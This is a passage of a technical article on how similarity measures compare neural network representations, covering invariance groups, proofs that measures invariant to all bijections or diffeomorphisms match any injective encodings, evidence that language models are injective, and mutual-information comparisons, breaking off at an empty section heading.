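# Nonlinear and Topological Invariance in Comparing Neural Representations, and When Equivalence Becomes Vacuous

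## What it means to treat two representations as the same

An artificial neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, in a series of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons, each of which produces one number, its activation, in response to the input. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, or vector. Researchers compare these vectors across networks to learn whether two systems have organised the same material in the same way. Machine learning researchers do this to track changes during training, or to see what a wider or deeper network does differently. Neuroscientists also make such comparisons, often between brain recordings and a trained network.

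Two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights will generally produce different activations for the same photograph, even though they may perform equally well. Calling their representations the same therefore requires deciding which differences to ignore. A strict researcher might ignore only the order of the neurons, while a very permissive one might ignore any difference that an invertible function could undo. Researchers disagree about how permissive the criterion can be before "the same" becomes meaningless.

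### Functions, tables and pairs

The word *representation* is used for two objects. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, define it as a function that maps each possible input to a point in the layer's activation space, which has one dimension for each of the layer's $p$ neurons. Researchers cannot record this function's value for every possible input, so they choose $n$ inputs, run them through the network and record the results in an $n \times p$ table, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the field, use *representation* for this table. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, connect the two meanings by treating the table as an approximation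 to the function over a discrete set of points.

A table of responses to $n$ inputs only approximates the function that produced it, because two functions can agree on all $n$ inputs and differ on the next one. Some properties, such as continuity, are also meaningful only for the function, since a table of 500 rows has gaps between all its points.

The choice of rows can matter more than anything done to the table afterwards. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) compared 27 representations of speech by how well each reproduced the known acoustic arrangement of vowels in fifteen languages. When they changed which vowel categories they included but kept the number fixed, the gap between two representations changed by 0.146 on average, while the effect they wanted to measure was 0.0545. A different similarity measure cannot fix this, because the researcher picks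 the categories before building the table.

Most comparisons use *paired inputs*, meaning that both networks receive the same $n$ inputs in the same order, so row 12 of both tables describes the same photograph. Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, study the harder case, where it is unknown which points in the two spaces correspond. They want to recover the *alignment map*, the function that carries each input's vector in one model to the same input's vector in the other. This is an ordinary regression problem when the inputs are paired, but otherwise the only clues are the distances between points within each space and the way the points spread out, which may not be enough to determine the map. If the data cover a sphere evenly, for example, every rotation of the sphere fits as well as the true map does, and collecting more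 data would not help.

### Measures and their invariance groups

A *similarity measure* takes two tables, $X$ and $Y$, and returns one number. (Some measures return a distance, so a low number means a close match.) Harvey and colleagues explain that the sum of squared differences between the two tables means little, because the order of the neurons is usually arbitrary. Swapping two columns of $Y$ changes this distance even though the network is the same. They call such a swap a "nuisance transformation" and look for distances that it does not change.

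A measure is *invariant* to a transformation if applying the transformation to either table leaves the score unchanged. All such transformations make up the measure's *invariance group*. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) lists the conditions a set of transformations must meet to be a group in the technical sense: it contains the transformation that does nothing, applying any two members in sequence is equivalent to applying a single member, and every member has an inverse in the set that undoes it.

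We need these conditions to use the word "same" consistently. Two representations are equivalent if some member of the group transforms one into the other. Every representation is equivalent to itself because the group includes the transformation that does nothing. If A is equivalent to B, then B is equivalent to A, because every member has an inverse. If A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C, because combining two members gives another member. The group therefore sorts all representations into separate classes. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that if $X$ and $Y$ belong to the same class, the measure gives the pair the same score it would give $X$ compared with itself.

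### The ladder of groups

The narrowest group in common use consists of *permutations*, which reorder the neurons. This is like rearranging the columns of a spreadsheet without changing their contents.

*Rotations* come next. A rotation preserves the distances and angles between points but turns the points relative to the neuron axes, so a single neuron afterward mixes what several neurons carried before. The group normally includes reflections as well, which it needs in order to contain the permutations, since swapping two axes is a reflection.

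*Invertible linear maps* allow stretching and slanting. If a rubber sheet is printed with squares and circles, such a map turns the squares into parallelograms and the circles into ellipses. Straight lines stay straight and parallel lines stay parallel, but lengths and angles generally change. *Affine* maps, which can also shift the whole sheet, are the last of the commonly used groups the survey lists.

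A *diffeomorphism* is a smooth *bijection* (a one-to-one correspondence between two sets) whose inverse is also smooth. The rubber sheet may now stretch by different amounts in different places, making the printed lines wavy, but it may not crease or tear. Syrota and colleagues assume that two good models of the same data differ by a diffeomorphism.

A *homeomorphism* need only be continuous in both directions, so it allows creases too. It can turn a circle of wire into a square, but it can't cut the wire or join separate parts of it. In *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) point to work on networks whose state evolves over time, which treats two systems as equivalent if a homeomorphism maps the motion of one onto the motion of the other.

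The broadest class of transformations is *all bijections*, continuous or not. If two representations count as the same whenever a bijection relates them, then it doesn't matter which activation vectors are close together, only whether two inputs have the same activation vector.

Each of these groups contains the ones before it, so moving to a larger group can merge classes but never split one. For example, two representations related by a rotation are still related by that rotation after other maps are added to the group. Suppose five networks place the same inputs in a plane, one along a square and the others along a long rectangle, a circle, an egg-shaped curve and a straight line. Suppose each input sits at the corresponding place on every shape, where the straight line is the loop cut at one point and pulled flat.

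| Differences forgiven | Shapes that count as the same | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations or rotations | None | 5 |
| Invertible linear maps | Square and rectangle | 4 |
| Diffeomorphisms | Square and rectangle; circle and egg | 3 |
| Homeomorphisms | All four closed curves | 2 |
| All bijections | All five | 1 |

Yao and colleagues describe a general tradeoff. Allowing a larger group of transformations leaves fewer quantities that one can attribute to the representation, while allowing a smaller group risks mistaking an accident of the coordinates for a property of the representation. The result in the last row of the table also holds beyond these shapes, because if every bijection is allowed, any two *injective* encodings of the same inputs (encodings that map different inputs to different vectors) are equivalent.

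The groups described so far act on a single activation space, so both layers must have the same number of neurons. When they don't, researchers may pad the narrower table with columns of zeros, as Williams and colleagues suggest. They may also look for a map from one set of activation vectors to the other that is linear, smooth, continuous or merely invertible.

Two common measures are invariant to different sets of transformations. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed *centred kernel alignment* (CKA) for neural networks. CKA subtracts the mean from each network's activations, takes the inner product of every pair of inputs' activation vectors within each network, and scores how well the two resulting $n$-by-$n$ tables agree. Rotating the activations, or multiplying them all by one positive factor, leaves the score unchanged,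 but other linear maps generally alter it. *Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted sum of each network's neurons such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then repeats the search for further sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and usually averages the correlations. Any invertible linear map, with or without a shift, leaves that average unchanged.

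### The Swiss roll

One kind of sameness does not fit on the ladder. If a sheet of paper with a dot at each end is rolled into a spiral, like a Swiss roll, the shortest route between the dots along the paper keeps its length because the paper has not stretched. Every other length and angle measured within the surface also stays the same, but the straight-line distance between the dots through the air becomes much shorter. A map that preserves lengths along a surface is an *isometry* of that surface. The properties it preserves are the surface's *intrinsic* geometry, and the way the surface sits in the space around it is its *extrinsic* geometry.

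Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino use the flat sheet and the roll to show how much the two can differ. All distances and angles along the surfaces are the same, but CKA and Procrustes distance both show high dissimilarity. Procrustes distance rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Conversely, a sheet with very fine crinkles lies almost exactly where a flat sheet would, but a route along it is longer.

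These isometries of a surface belong neither above nor below the linear maps in the nested hierarchy. Rolling up a flat sheet is an isometry but is not linear, while stretching the sheet to twice its length is linear but is not an isometry. Bending therefore counts as a difference under CCA but not in a comparison of intrinsic geometry, and the reverse holds for linear stretching. Yao and colleagues use "isometry" more narrowly, for maps that preserve every distance in the surrounding space (rotations, reflections and shifts), which excludes rolling up a sheet.

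### Why choose a broad group, and why avoid one

One reason to treat representations with different geometries as the same is that networks may encode the same content in different ways. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, suggest that the exact distances in a brain area or network layer may vary between people, or between networks with different random initializations, while inputs that are neighbours in one system remain neighbours in another. They argue that large distances are especially likely to vary, because once a system can tell two stimuli apart perfectly, moving them further apart gains nothing. Syrota and colleagues add that the training objective generally does not fix the geometry of a model's activations, so models can rearrange them in ways that distort straight-line distances.

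Kornblith and colleagues describe an argument for treating two representations as the same when they differ only by an invertible linear map, though they go on to criticise its conclusion. If we multiply a layer's activations by an invertible matrix $A$ and the next layer's weights by $A^{-1}$, the two changes cancel. The network's output stays the same for every input, so it seems odd to say that the representation has changed.

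A measure that ignores accidental differences between representations may also ignore real ones. Lin and Kriegeskorte raise this concern about their own proposal, since reducing distances to a list of neighbours could remove the very information that separates two regions with different functions. Kornblith and colleagues raise it even for linear maps. A measure invariant to all linear maps ignores the scale of directions in activation space, so it can give the same score to two networks that agree only in their few dominant directions of variation as to two that agree only in directions with little variation. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, separate *what* information a representation encodes from *how* it encodes it. They find that representations that look distinct to a rigid observer may be identical to a more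 flexible one. This can be a reason to want the flexible observer or to distrust it, depending on whether the comparison is meant to cover how the information is encoded.

Klabunde and colleagues say that a measure should be invariant to exactly those transformations under which one regards the representations as equivalent. A measure that is invariant to too few transformations separates equivalent representations, while one that is invariant to too many fails to separate some that differ. The right set of transformations depends on the case. Rotation is usually harmless, but the survey mentions word embeddings (vectors that stand for words) whose designers have given each axis a meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright", and rotating these would destroy that meaning.

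Applying the rule requires knowing which representations are equivalent. Yao and colleagues argue that the network's architecture partly determines this. Some changes to the weights alter a layer's activations but leave the network's output the same for every input. A claim about the function the network computes, rather than about one particular set of weights, must hold both before and after such a change. The group must therefore include every transformation of the activations that such changes can produce in that architecture. This is the smallest group a researcher can use, but they may choose a larger one.

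## Why any two injective encodings match when every invertible map is allowed

It takes only a few lines to prove that any two injective encodings of the same inputs are equivalent under bijections.

Let $S$ be a set of inputs, and let $f$ and $g$ be the representations that two networks compute. Suppose both are injective. Each activation vector $a$ that the first network produces then comes from exactly one input, which we write as $f^{-1}(a)$. Giving that input to the second network produces the vector $g(f^{-1}(a))$, so we can define a map from one set of activation vectors to the other:

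$$h = g \circ f^{-1}, \qquad h(f(x)) = g(x) \text{ for every input } x.$$

Every vector in $g(S)$ equals $g(x)$ for some $x$, so $h$ maps $f(x)$ to it. The map $h$ is also injective, because if $h(f(x)) = h(f(y))$, then $g(x) = g(y)$, and since $g$ is injective, $x = y$. So $h$ is a bijection from $f(S)$ to $g(S)$, and a measure invariant to bijections must give $f$ and $g$ the same score as $g$ and itself, which is the maximum.

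The proof does not depend on what the networks have learned. Suppose $f$ is a trained image classifier's representation and $g$ assigns each photograph a random serial number without repeats. Both are injective, so they match perfectly. The map $h$ is a lookup table that pairs each activation vector with its photograph's serial number.

### What remains is which inputs a network merges

Not every representation is injective. The *fibre* of a representation at a given vector is the set of all inputs that the representation maps to that vector. The fibres divide the inputs into non-overlapping groups, and each group contains one input if the representation is injective. When every bijection is allowed, two representations are equivalent if and only if they have the same fibres.

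To prove this, suppose first that $g(x) = h(f(x))$ for every $x$, where $h$ is a bijection. If $f(x) = f(y)$, applying $h$ to both sides gives $g(x) = g(y)$. Conversely, if $g(x) = g(y)$, then $h(f(x)) = h(f(y))$, and because $h$ is one-to-one, $f(x) = f(y)$. The two networks therefore merge exactly the same pairs of inputs.

Now suppose the fibres are the same, and define $h$ by $h(f(x)) = g(x)$. This is well defined because equal fibres mean that $g(x) = g(y)$ whenever $f(x) = f(y)$. The converse also holds, so $h$ is one-to-one, and it reaches every vector in $g(S)$ by construction.

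For example, take four photographs showing a red car, a blue car, a red bus and a blue bus. One network ignores colour, so it merges the two cars and merges the two buses. Another ignores the type of vehicle and merges by colour. A bijection-invariant measure can distinguish these networks from each other and from a network that merges nothing. But four inputs can be divided into groups in only 15 ways, so such a measure can distinguish at most 15 kinds of representation of these photographs. One of these kinds contains every injective representation, however it arranges the four points.

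### Requiring continuity or smoothness

Requiring $h$ to be continuous often excludes nothing, not even lookup tables. If $f$ and $g$ are continuous and injective on a *compact* input space, then $h$ is automatically a homeomorphism. A set in ordinary Euclidean space is compact if it is bounded and contains its own boundary. For example, the set of all greyscale images of a fixed size, with every pixel between 0 and 1, is compact.

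The proof depends on $f^{-1}$ being continuous. Any closed subset of a compact space is compact, and a continuous function sends compact sets to compact sets, which are closed in Euclidean space. So $f$ sends closed sets to closed sets, which is equivalent to $f^{-1}$ being continuous. The map $h = g \circ f^{-1}$ is then continuous because it is a composition of two continuous functions, and the same argument with $f$ and $g$ swapped shows that $h^{-1}$ is continuous.

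Without compactness this can fail. If we wrap the interval from 0 up to but not including 1 once around a circle, the map is continuous and injective, but numbers just below 1 land next to the image of 0, so the inverse sends some neighbouring points on the circle to opposite ends of the interval. The straight line in the earlier example of five shapes failed to match the closed curves for a different reason. Its encoding cut the loop of inputs at one point, a discontinuity that a network made of continuous operations cannot produce.

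A *smooth embedding* of a compact manifold is a smooth injective map whose Jacobian (the matrix of its first derivatives) never sends a nonzero direction of movement to zero. If $f$ and $g$ are both smooth embeddings, the inverse function theorem makes $f^{-1}$ smooth on the image of $f$, so $h$ is a diffeomorphism. The Jacobian condition excludes maps such as $t \mapsto t^3$ on the numbers from $-1$ to 1, which is smooth and injective but has the cube root as its inverse, whose slope at zero is infinite. Moving from homeomorphisms to diffeomorphisms lets a researcher detect places where a network briefly stops responding to a change in its input, but it does not help separate two networks that respond everywhere.

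### Finite samples

Researchers usually have a table with $n$ rows, and every map on a finite set of points in activation space is continuous because each point is isolated. Continuity can restrict the choice of map only if they require a homeomorphism of the whole activation space that carries one table onto the other.

In one dimension, requiring the map to be a homeomorphism does restrict the match. Suppose a single neuron encodes four inputs as 0, 1, 2, 3, and a neuron in another network encodes the same inputs, in the same order, as 2, 0, 3, 1. Every homeomorphism of the line is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. A map from the first codes to the second would have to fall from 2 to 0, rise to 3 and fall to 1, so it cannot be a homeomorphism.

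Now add a second neuron to each network, and let it output zero for every input. The codes become points on the horizontal axis of a plane, and three simple maps of the plane carry one set onto the other. Let $p$ be the cubic polynomial that takes the values 2, 0, 3, 1 at 0, 1, 2, 3:

$$p(x) = 2 - \tfrac{47}{6}x + \tfrac{15}{2}x^2 - \tfrac{5}{3}x^3.$$

The function $q(y) = 3 - p(y)$ happens to undo $p$ on these four values, so $q(2) = 0$, $q(0) = 1$, $q(3) = 2$ and $q(1) = 3$. The first step slides each vertical line up or down, sending $(x, y)$ to $(x, y + p(x))$. The second slides each horizontal line sideways, sending $(x, y)$ to $(x - q(y), y)$. The third is a quarter turn, which sends $(x, y)$ to $(y, -x)$.

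| Input | Start | After the vertical slide | After the sideways slide | After the quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| C | (2, 0) | (2, 3) | (0, 3) | (3, 0) |
| D | (3, 0) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Each step is smooth and has a smooth inverse, since we can undo a slide by sliding back. The combined map is therefore a diffeomorphism of the plane. Adding a second neuron makes the two encodings match perfectly when they didn't before, even though that neuron carries no information.

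The same holds for any number of points. Michor and Vizman, in *n-transitivity of certain diffeomorphism groups*, prove that for any two lists of $n$ distinct points on a connected smooth manifold of dimension at least 2, such as $\mathbb{R}^d$ with $d \geq 2$, some diffeomorphism carries each point in the first list to the corresponding point in the second. The diffeomorphism can be chosen to move only points inside a bounded region.

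One way to prove this is to slide the points to their destinations one at a time. *Homology stability for symmetric diffeomorphism and mapping class groups* (2015) gives this argument, which works in two or more dimensions because each point can take a path that avoids all the others. On a line, one point cannot get past another. Michor and Vizman instead treat an arrangement of $n$ distinct points as a single point in a larger space. A diffeomorphism can reach every nearby arrangement by nudging the points separately, so the arrangements reachable from any given start form an open set. Two such sets either coincide or do not overlap. In two or more dimensions the space of arrangements is connected, so it cannot be divided into several non-overlapping open sets, and every arrangement is therefore reachable from every other.

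Their theorem also holds for some much narrower groups, including maps that preserve the volume of every region and maps that are *real-analytic*, meaning that a power series describes them near each point. Adding these conditions therefore doesn't help a researcher who has $n$ distinct rows in each table. Even if they shuffled the rows of one table so that every input had the wrong partner, a measure invariant to diffeomorphisms would return the same perfect score.

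### With enough neurons, linear maps are already too many

Kornblith and colleagues prove a similar result for invertible linear maps, so the problem does not depend on nonlinearity. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables with $n$ rows (examples) and $p$ columns (neurons), both of rank $n$, so that no row is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many neurons as examples. Suppose a measure $s$ satisfies $s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z)$ for every table $Z$ and every invertible $p \times p$ matrix $A$. Then $s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z)$.

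The proof only needs a matrix $A$ with $XA = Y$. The $n$ rows of $X$ are independent vectors in a $p$-dimensional space, so we can add $p - n$ further rows to make an invertible square matrix $\tilde X$. Do the same to $Y$ to get $\tilde Y$, and set

$$A = \tilde X^{-1}\tilde Y.$$

This $A$ is invertible because both factors are. Since $\tilde X A = \tilde Y$, the first $n$ rows give $XA = Y$, so $s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z)$. Choosing $Z = Y$ gives $s(X, Y) = s(Y, Y)$, which means that comparing the two networks gives the same score as comparing the second network with itself.

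If the group also contains shifts, one fewer neuron is enough. The responses of two neurons to three photographs form a triangle in the plane, and an affine map can turn any triangle into any other. The same applies when researchers subtract each column's mean before a comparison, as they do for CCA. Centred tables have rank at most $n - 1$, and if both reach that rank, every canonical correlation is 1.

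Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have more neurons in a layer than the training set has images. A researcher comparing such layers with a linearly invariant measure would need more images than the network was trained on. A measure invariant only to rotations does not have this problem, because rotations preserve the distances between examples however many neurons there are.

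Whether a match is trivial therefore depends on the sample size as well as the kind of map. With $p$ neurons and $n$ photographs, an invertible linear map has $p^2$ adjustable numbers, while matching two tables imposes $np$ conditions. These conditions are easy to satisfy with 1,000 neurons and 500 photographs, but with 50,000 photographs a linear match would be a remarkable fact about the two networks. For diffeomorphisms in two or more dimensions, collecting more photographs never makes a match informative, because Michor and Vizman's theorem holds for every finite $n$.

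### Are language models injective?

The composition argument would matter little if real networks routinely gave different inputs the same representation. *Transformers*, the architecture behind most current language models, seem likely to do so. Badger (2026) points out in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* that a transformer's linear transformations, normalization layers and attention operations are not themselves injective. Normalization, for instance, typically subtracts the average of a vector's entries, so two vectors that differ by a constant added to every entry produce the same output.

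A composition of such components can still be injective on the inputs it actually receives. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) study the map from a prompt to the activation vector at its last *token* (a word or piece of a word). There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, and normalization merges two of them only if their vectors differ in exactly the way it ignores. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that such coincidences have probability zero in a *decoder-only* transformer, in which each position depends only on the text up to that point, with real-analytic components. They assume that the starting weights are drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and that training consists of finitely many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

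Their proof starts with two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so either it is zero for all weights or the set of weights where it is zero has no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. They rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. Random starting weights therefore avoid the zero set with probability one. The set of weights that a gradient-descent step would move into a zero-volume set also has zero volume, so the trained weights avoid the zero set with probability one too.

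The theorem applies to a transformer both at random initialisation and after training, so both versions give every prompt its own vector. By the fibre criterion, they are equivalent under bijections. A measure invariant under bijections therefore cannot detect anything the model learns from its training text.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions directly. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, a mixed collection of documents and Python code, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about five billion in all. They counted two vectors as colliding if they were less than $10^{-6}$ apart, and found no collisions in any model or layer. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 in the last. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each,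 and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

These searches cover a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, so they cannot establish injectivity without the theorem. They are better evidence of injectivity on the samples researchers use to compare networks, which usually contain far fewer than 100,000 inputs.

An inverse can exist even when it is hard to compute. Badger froze several trained language models and trained a second network to reconstruct the input text from the last token's final vector. With a Llama model of about one billion parameters, the second network identified 34.8% of tokens in 16-token passages and 5.3% in 512-token passages. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small, each 20 tokens long, but they had the vectors at every position and could rerun the model on candidate tokens until one matched. The results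 are compatible, and Badger accepts that language models are almost certain to be invertible on a finite set of inputs. The composition argument requires only that the inverse exists, so it holds even when reconstruction is poor.

### ReLU, pooling, class collapse and rounding

The theorem does not cover networks that use *ReLU*, a common activation function that replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. ReLU has a corner at zero, so it is not real-analytic, and Nikolaou and colleagues list non-smooth activations among the ways to create collisions. If two inputs make every neuron in a layer negative, the layer sends both to the zero vector. This can happen for a whole region of weights, unlike the coincidences in their proof, but it is rare in wide layers. If each neuron is independently as likely to be negative as positive for a given input, a layer of 10 neurons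 outputs all zeros in about one in 1,000 draws of the weights. With 100 neurons, the chance is below one in $10^{30}$.

*Pooling* summarises a patch of an image by one number. Max pooling keeps the largest value, so it gives 5 for a patch containing 1, 5, 2, 0 and for one containing 3, 5, 4, 1. Averaging over the whole image discards a pattern's position. If two networks discard different things, their fibres differ. But a random sample of photographs is unlikely to contain two that agree in every pooled value, so both networks may look injective on the sample even though neither is injective on all images. To reveal the difference, a researcher must include inputs that one network should merge, such as an image and a shifted copy.

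Training can also push all examples of a class towards one vector. If this *class collapse* were complete, the fibres would be the classes, and any two networks that had collapsed the same classes would be equivalent under bijections. But if the cat photographs end up $10^{-5}$ apart instead, the representation is injective on them, and a bijection-invariant measure cannot distinguish it from one that spreads them widely. The fibre criterion depends on exact equality, so a change too small to affect any practical use of the network can change the result.

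*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) assumes injective layers in a proof about matching networks to algorithms. It shows that transformers almost surely have such layers at initialisation, but only for real-valued weights and activations. Computers store activations with limited precision, which can make injectivity on all prompts impossible. For example, a layer with 4,096 neurons, each stored in 32 bits, has at most $2^{131{,}072}$ different states for each token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each added token multiplies the number of possible prompts by about $2^{17}$. At about 7,700 tokens, there are more possible prompts than states for the last token, so at least two prompts must give it the same state.

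That counting argument does not show how often a sample contains a collision, and the evidence suggests that it hardly ever does. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding the weights of three models to 8 or 4 bits. They report that rounding more than doubled the smallest distance between final-layer vectors. Their figures support this for all three models at 8 bits, but at 4 bits the distance for Mistral-7B rose only from 1.136 to 1.748. Raw distances also depend on the overall scale of the activations, so a larger distance does not necessarily mean that the prompts are easier to tell apart. Rounding the weights is also a different test from rounding the activations, which merges nearby vectors directly.

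### Cases the argument does not reach

Building $h$ requires knowing which two vectors came from the same input, so it can't be done with unpaired data. Bijections are still not a useful standard in that case, because any two tables with $n$ distinct rows have a bijection between them, even if one network received photographs and the other received speech. Unpaired comparisons become informative when the map must be continuous and the inputs form different shapes. For example, a continuous injective encoding of every horizontal direction a head can face is a closed loop, while such an encoding of every position along a corridor is a segment with two ends. No homeomorphism exists between the loop and the segment.

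Noise is a more substantial exception. If the same photograph produces a different vector each time, as in recordings from a brain, a representation assigns each input a cloud of possible vectors. These clouds may overlap, and if they do, no invertible map can separate them. Suppose a neuron responds to one photograph with an average of 0 and to another with an average of 1, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in both cases. An ideal observer who sees one response, and knows that the photographs are equally likely, guesses wrongly about 31% of the time. If the averages in another network are 0 and 10 with the same noise, the error rate is about three in ten million. Multiplying the first neuron's output by 10 would match the averages but would also multiply the noise, leaving the error rate at 31%. Measures such as mutual information can detect this difference. However, most trained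 networks always give the same output for the same input, so the researcher has to add any noise and decide how much to use.

The last exception arises when the map must cover the whole activation space, as in the example with codes on a line. Suppose the inputs are the angles of a rotating object, and each network has three neurons. One network places the angles around an ordinary circle, and the other places them along a closed curve tied in a trefoil knot. Matching points by angle gives a homeomorphism between the two curves, but no homeomorphism of the three-dimensional space carries one curve onto the other. Such a map would also have to carry the space around the circle onto the space around the knot, and those spaces differ. For a loop of string around the circle, all that matters is how many times it passes through the ring and in which direction, but around the knot, the order in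 which it passes the different strands can matter too.

Adding a fourth neuron removes the distinction, even if its activation is always zero. In four dimensions, one strand can move past another by using the extra direction, so the knot comes undone. This follows from a general result in the survey *Embedding and knotting of manifolds in Euclidean spaces*. Every $n$-dimensional manifold *unknots* in $\mathbb{R}^m$ when $m \geq 2n + 2$, meaning we can continuously deform any embedding into any other without the manifold crossing itself. For a circle, $n = 1$, so four dimensions are enough. A layer with 768 neurons is wide enough for every input manifold of up to 383 dimensions.

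Doubling the number of neurons is enough to match homeomorphic closed sets even when they are not manifolds. *PIGTIKAL (puzzles in geometry that I know and love)* (2009) presents Victor Klee's construction for any two such sets in $\mathbb{R}^m$. It extends the homeomorphism and its inverse to continuous functions on all of $\mathbb{R}^m$, then uses them in the same two slides and quarter turn that matched the four codes, now in $\mathbb{R}^{2m}$. The extended functions need not be invertible, because a slide is invertible whatever function sets its size. Robinson and Sánchez-Gabites (2013), in *On finite-dimensional attractors of homeomorphisms*, prove a version for a compact set mapped to itself. Their map sends every point to its assigned partner and every sufficiently large box centred at zero into itself, so forbidding maps that send points far away does not prevent the match either.

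Williams and colleagues suggest padding a narrow table with columns of zeros when layers have different widths. If the group contains only rotations, this padding leaves the Procrustes distance unchanged. If the group contains all homeomorphisms of the whole space, however, padding can make two representations match when they otherwise would not.

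## The view that information content is what should be compared

Even a measure that ignores every invertible map can detect which inputs each network merges. Mutual information turns that comparison into a number. Choose an input at random, and let $A$ and $B$ be the activation vectors it produces in two networks. If each can take only finitely many values, then

$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A\mid B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

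The *entropy* $H(A)$ measures our uncertainty about $A$ in bits, and $H(A\mid B)$ is the uncertainty that remains on average once we know $B$.

Mutual information detects relationships that linear measures miss. Suppose a neuron outputs −2, −1, 1 or 2 equally often, and a neuron in another network outputs the square of that number. Their correlation is zero, so CCA and linear CKA would both score the pair zero. But the first neuron determines the second, which outputs 1 and 4 equally often, so the two share 1 bit of mutual information.

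Mutual information also doesn't require choosing axes or units, and it applies to layers of different widths without padding. A thermometer marked in Fahrenheit carries the same information about the temperature as one marked in Celsius or on a logarithmic scale. If we care about what information a network retains about its input, rather than how it arranges that information, a measure that doesn't depend on the scale seems right.

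### Single neurons and whole layers

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) used mutual information to compare individual neurons. They trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights, and looked for a counterpart in one network for each neuron in another. They first paired neurons by correlation across a set of validation images, then repeated the matching with mutual information in case correlation had missed nonlinear dependence. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same, so they concluded that correlation was adequate. But the best pairs are a weak test, because their correlations were already close to 1 and a nonlinear measure could add little.

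Comparing whole layers differs from comparing single neurons because a layer usually retains enough information to identify a photograph. A single neuron discards almost everything about the photograph, so two neurons may share a lot of information or very little.

Matching neurons one at a time also depends on the axes. Suppose the inputs are pairs of random bits, $b_1$ and $b_2$. One network's layer has a neuron for each bit. The other's has a neuron for $b_1$ and a neuron for the *XOR* of the bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Each layer determines the other, so the layers share 2 bits of information. The best one-to-one matching pairs the two $b_1$ neurons, which share 1 bit of information, and pairs $b_2$ with the XOR. The second pair shares no information, because learning whether the bits differ does not help us guess $b_2$ unless we also know $b_1$.

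### Eight inputs, three bits

Between whole layers, mutual information is invariant to every invertible map. The proof uses the *data-processing inequality*: applying a function to a variable cannot increase the information it carries about another variable. If $\varphi$ is invertible, we can apply the inequality twice, first to $\varphi$ and then to its inverse:

$$I(A;B) \;\ge\; I(\varphi(A);B) \;\ge\; I(\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(A));B) = I(A;B).$$

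The two ends are equal, so the middle term equals them too. The same argument works for $B$. When there are finitely many values, this follows directly from the formula for mutual information, since $\varphi$ renames the values without changing their probabilities.

Suppose there are eight equally likely inputs, labelled by three bits. An injective encoding $A$ gives each input a different vector, so each vector has probability 1/8 and the entropy is $H(A)=\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If a second encoding $B$ is also injective, its vector determines the input and therefore the vector in $A$, so $H(A\mid B)=0$ and $I(A;B)=3$ bits.

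Encodings that merge inputs get lower values. A network that keeps only the first two bits shares 2 bits with any injective encoding and 1 bit with a network that keeps only the last two. It shares only 2 bits with itself, so the raw value is a poor similarity score. Dividing the raw value by the larger of the two entropies gives a score that is 1 exactly when the two networks merge the same inputs.

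Kornblith and colleagues conclude that mutual information is not useful for comparing representations. They point out that in a network designed to be invertible, the mutual information between any two layers equals the entropy of the input, so the first layer matches the last as well as it matches itself. The same happens in an ordinary network if its layers are injective on the sampled inputs. With 50,000 distinct photographs, every pair of such layers shares $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, both before and after training. Normalising doesn't help, because it makes every score 1. The objection is decisive for layers that give every sampled input a distinct representation, but it does not apply to Li and colleagues' single neurons.

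### Continuous inputs

If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information between them and a layer is usually infinite. Suppose a neuron doubles a random number between 0 and 1. Each additional binary digit of the output reveals another binary digit of the input, and there is no last digit. The review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) cites a theorem that the mutual information between a continuous input and a layer is infinite for many common activation functions, including the S-shaped sigmoid and tanh.

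If layers $A$ and $B$ are both injective functions of the input, each is an invertible function of the other, so $I(A;B) = I(A;A)$, which is infinite when $A$ is continuous. Two single neurons usually share a finite amount of information, because neither determines the other exactly.

### The information-plane dispute

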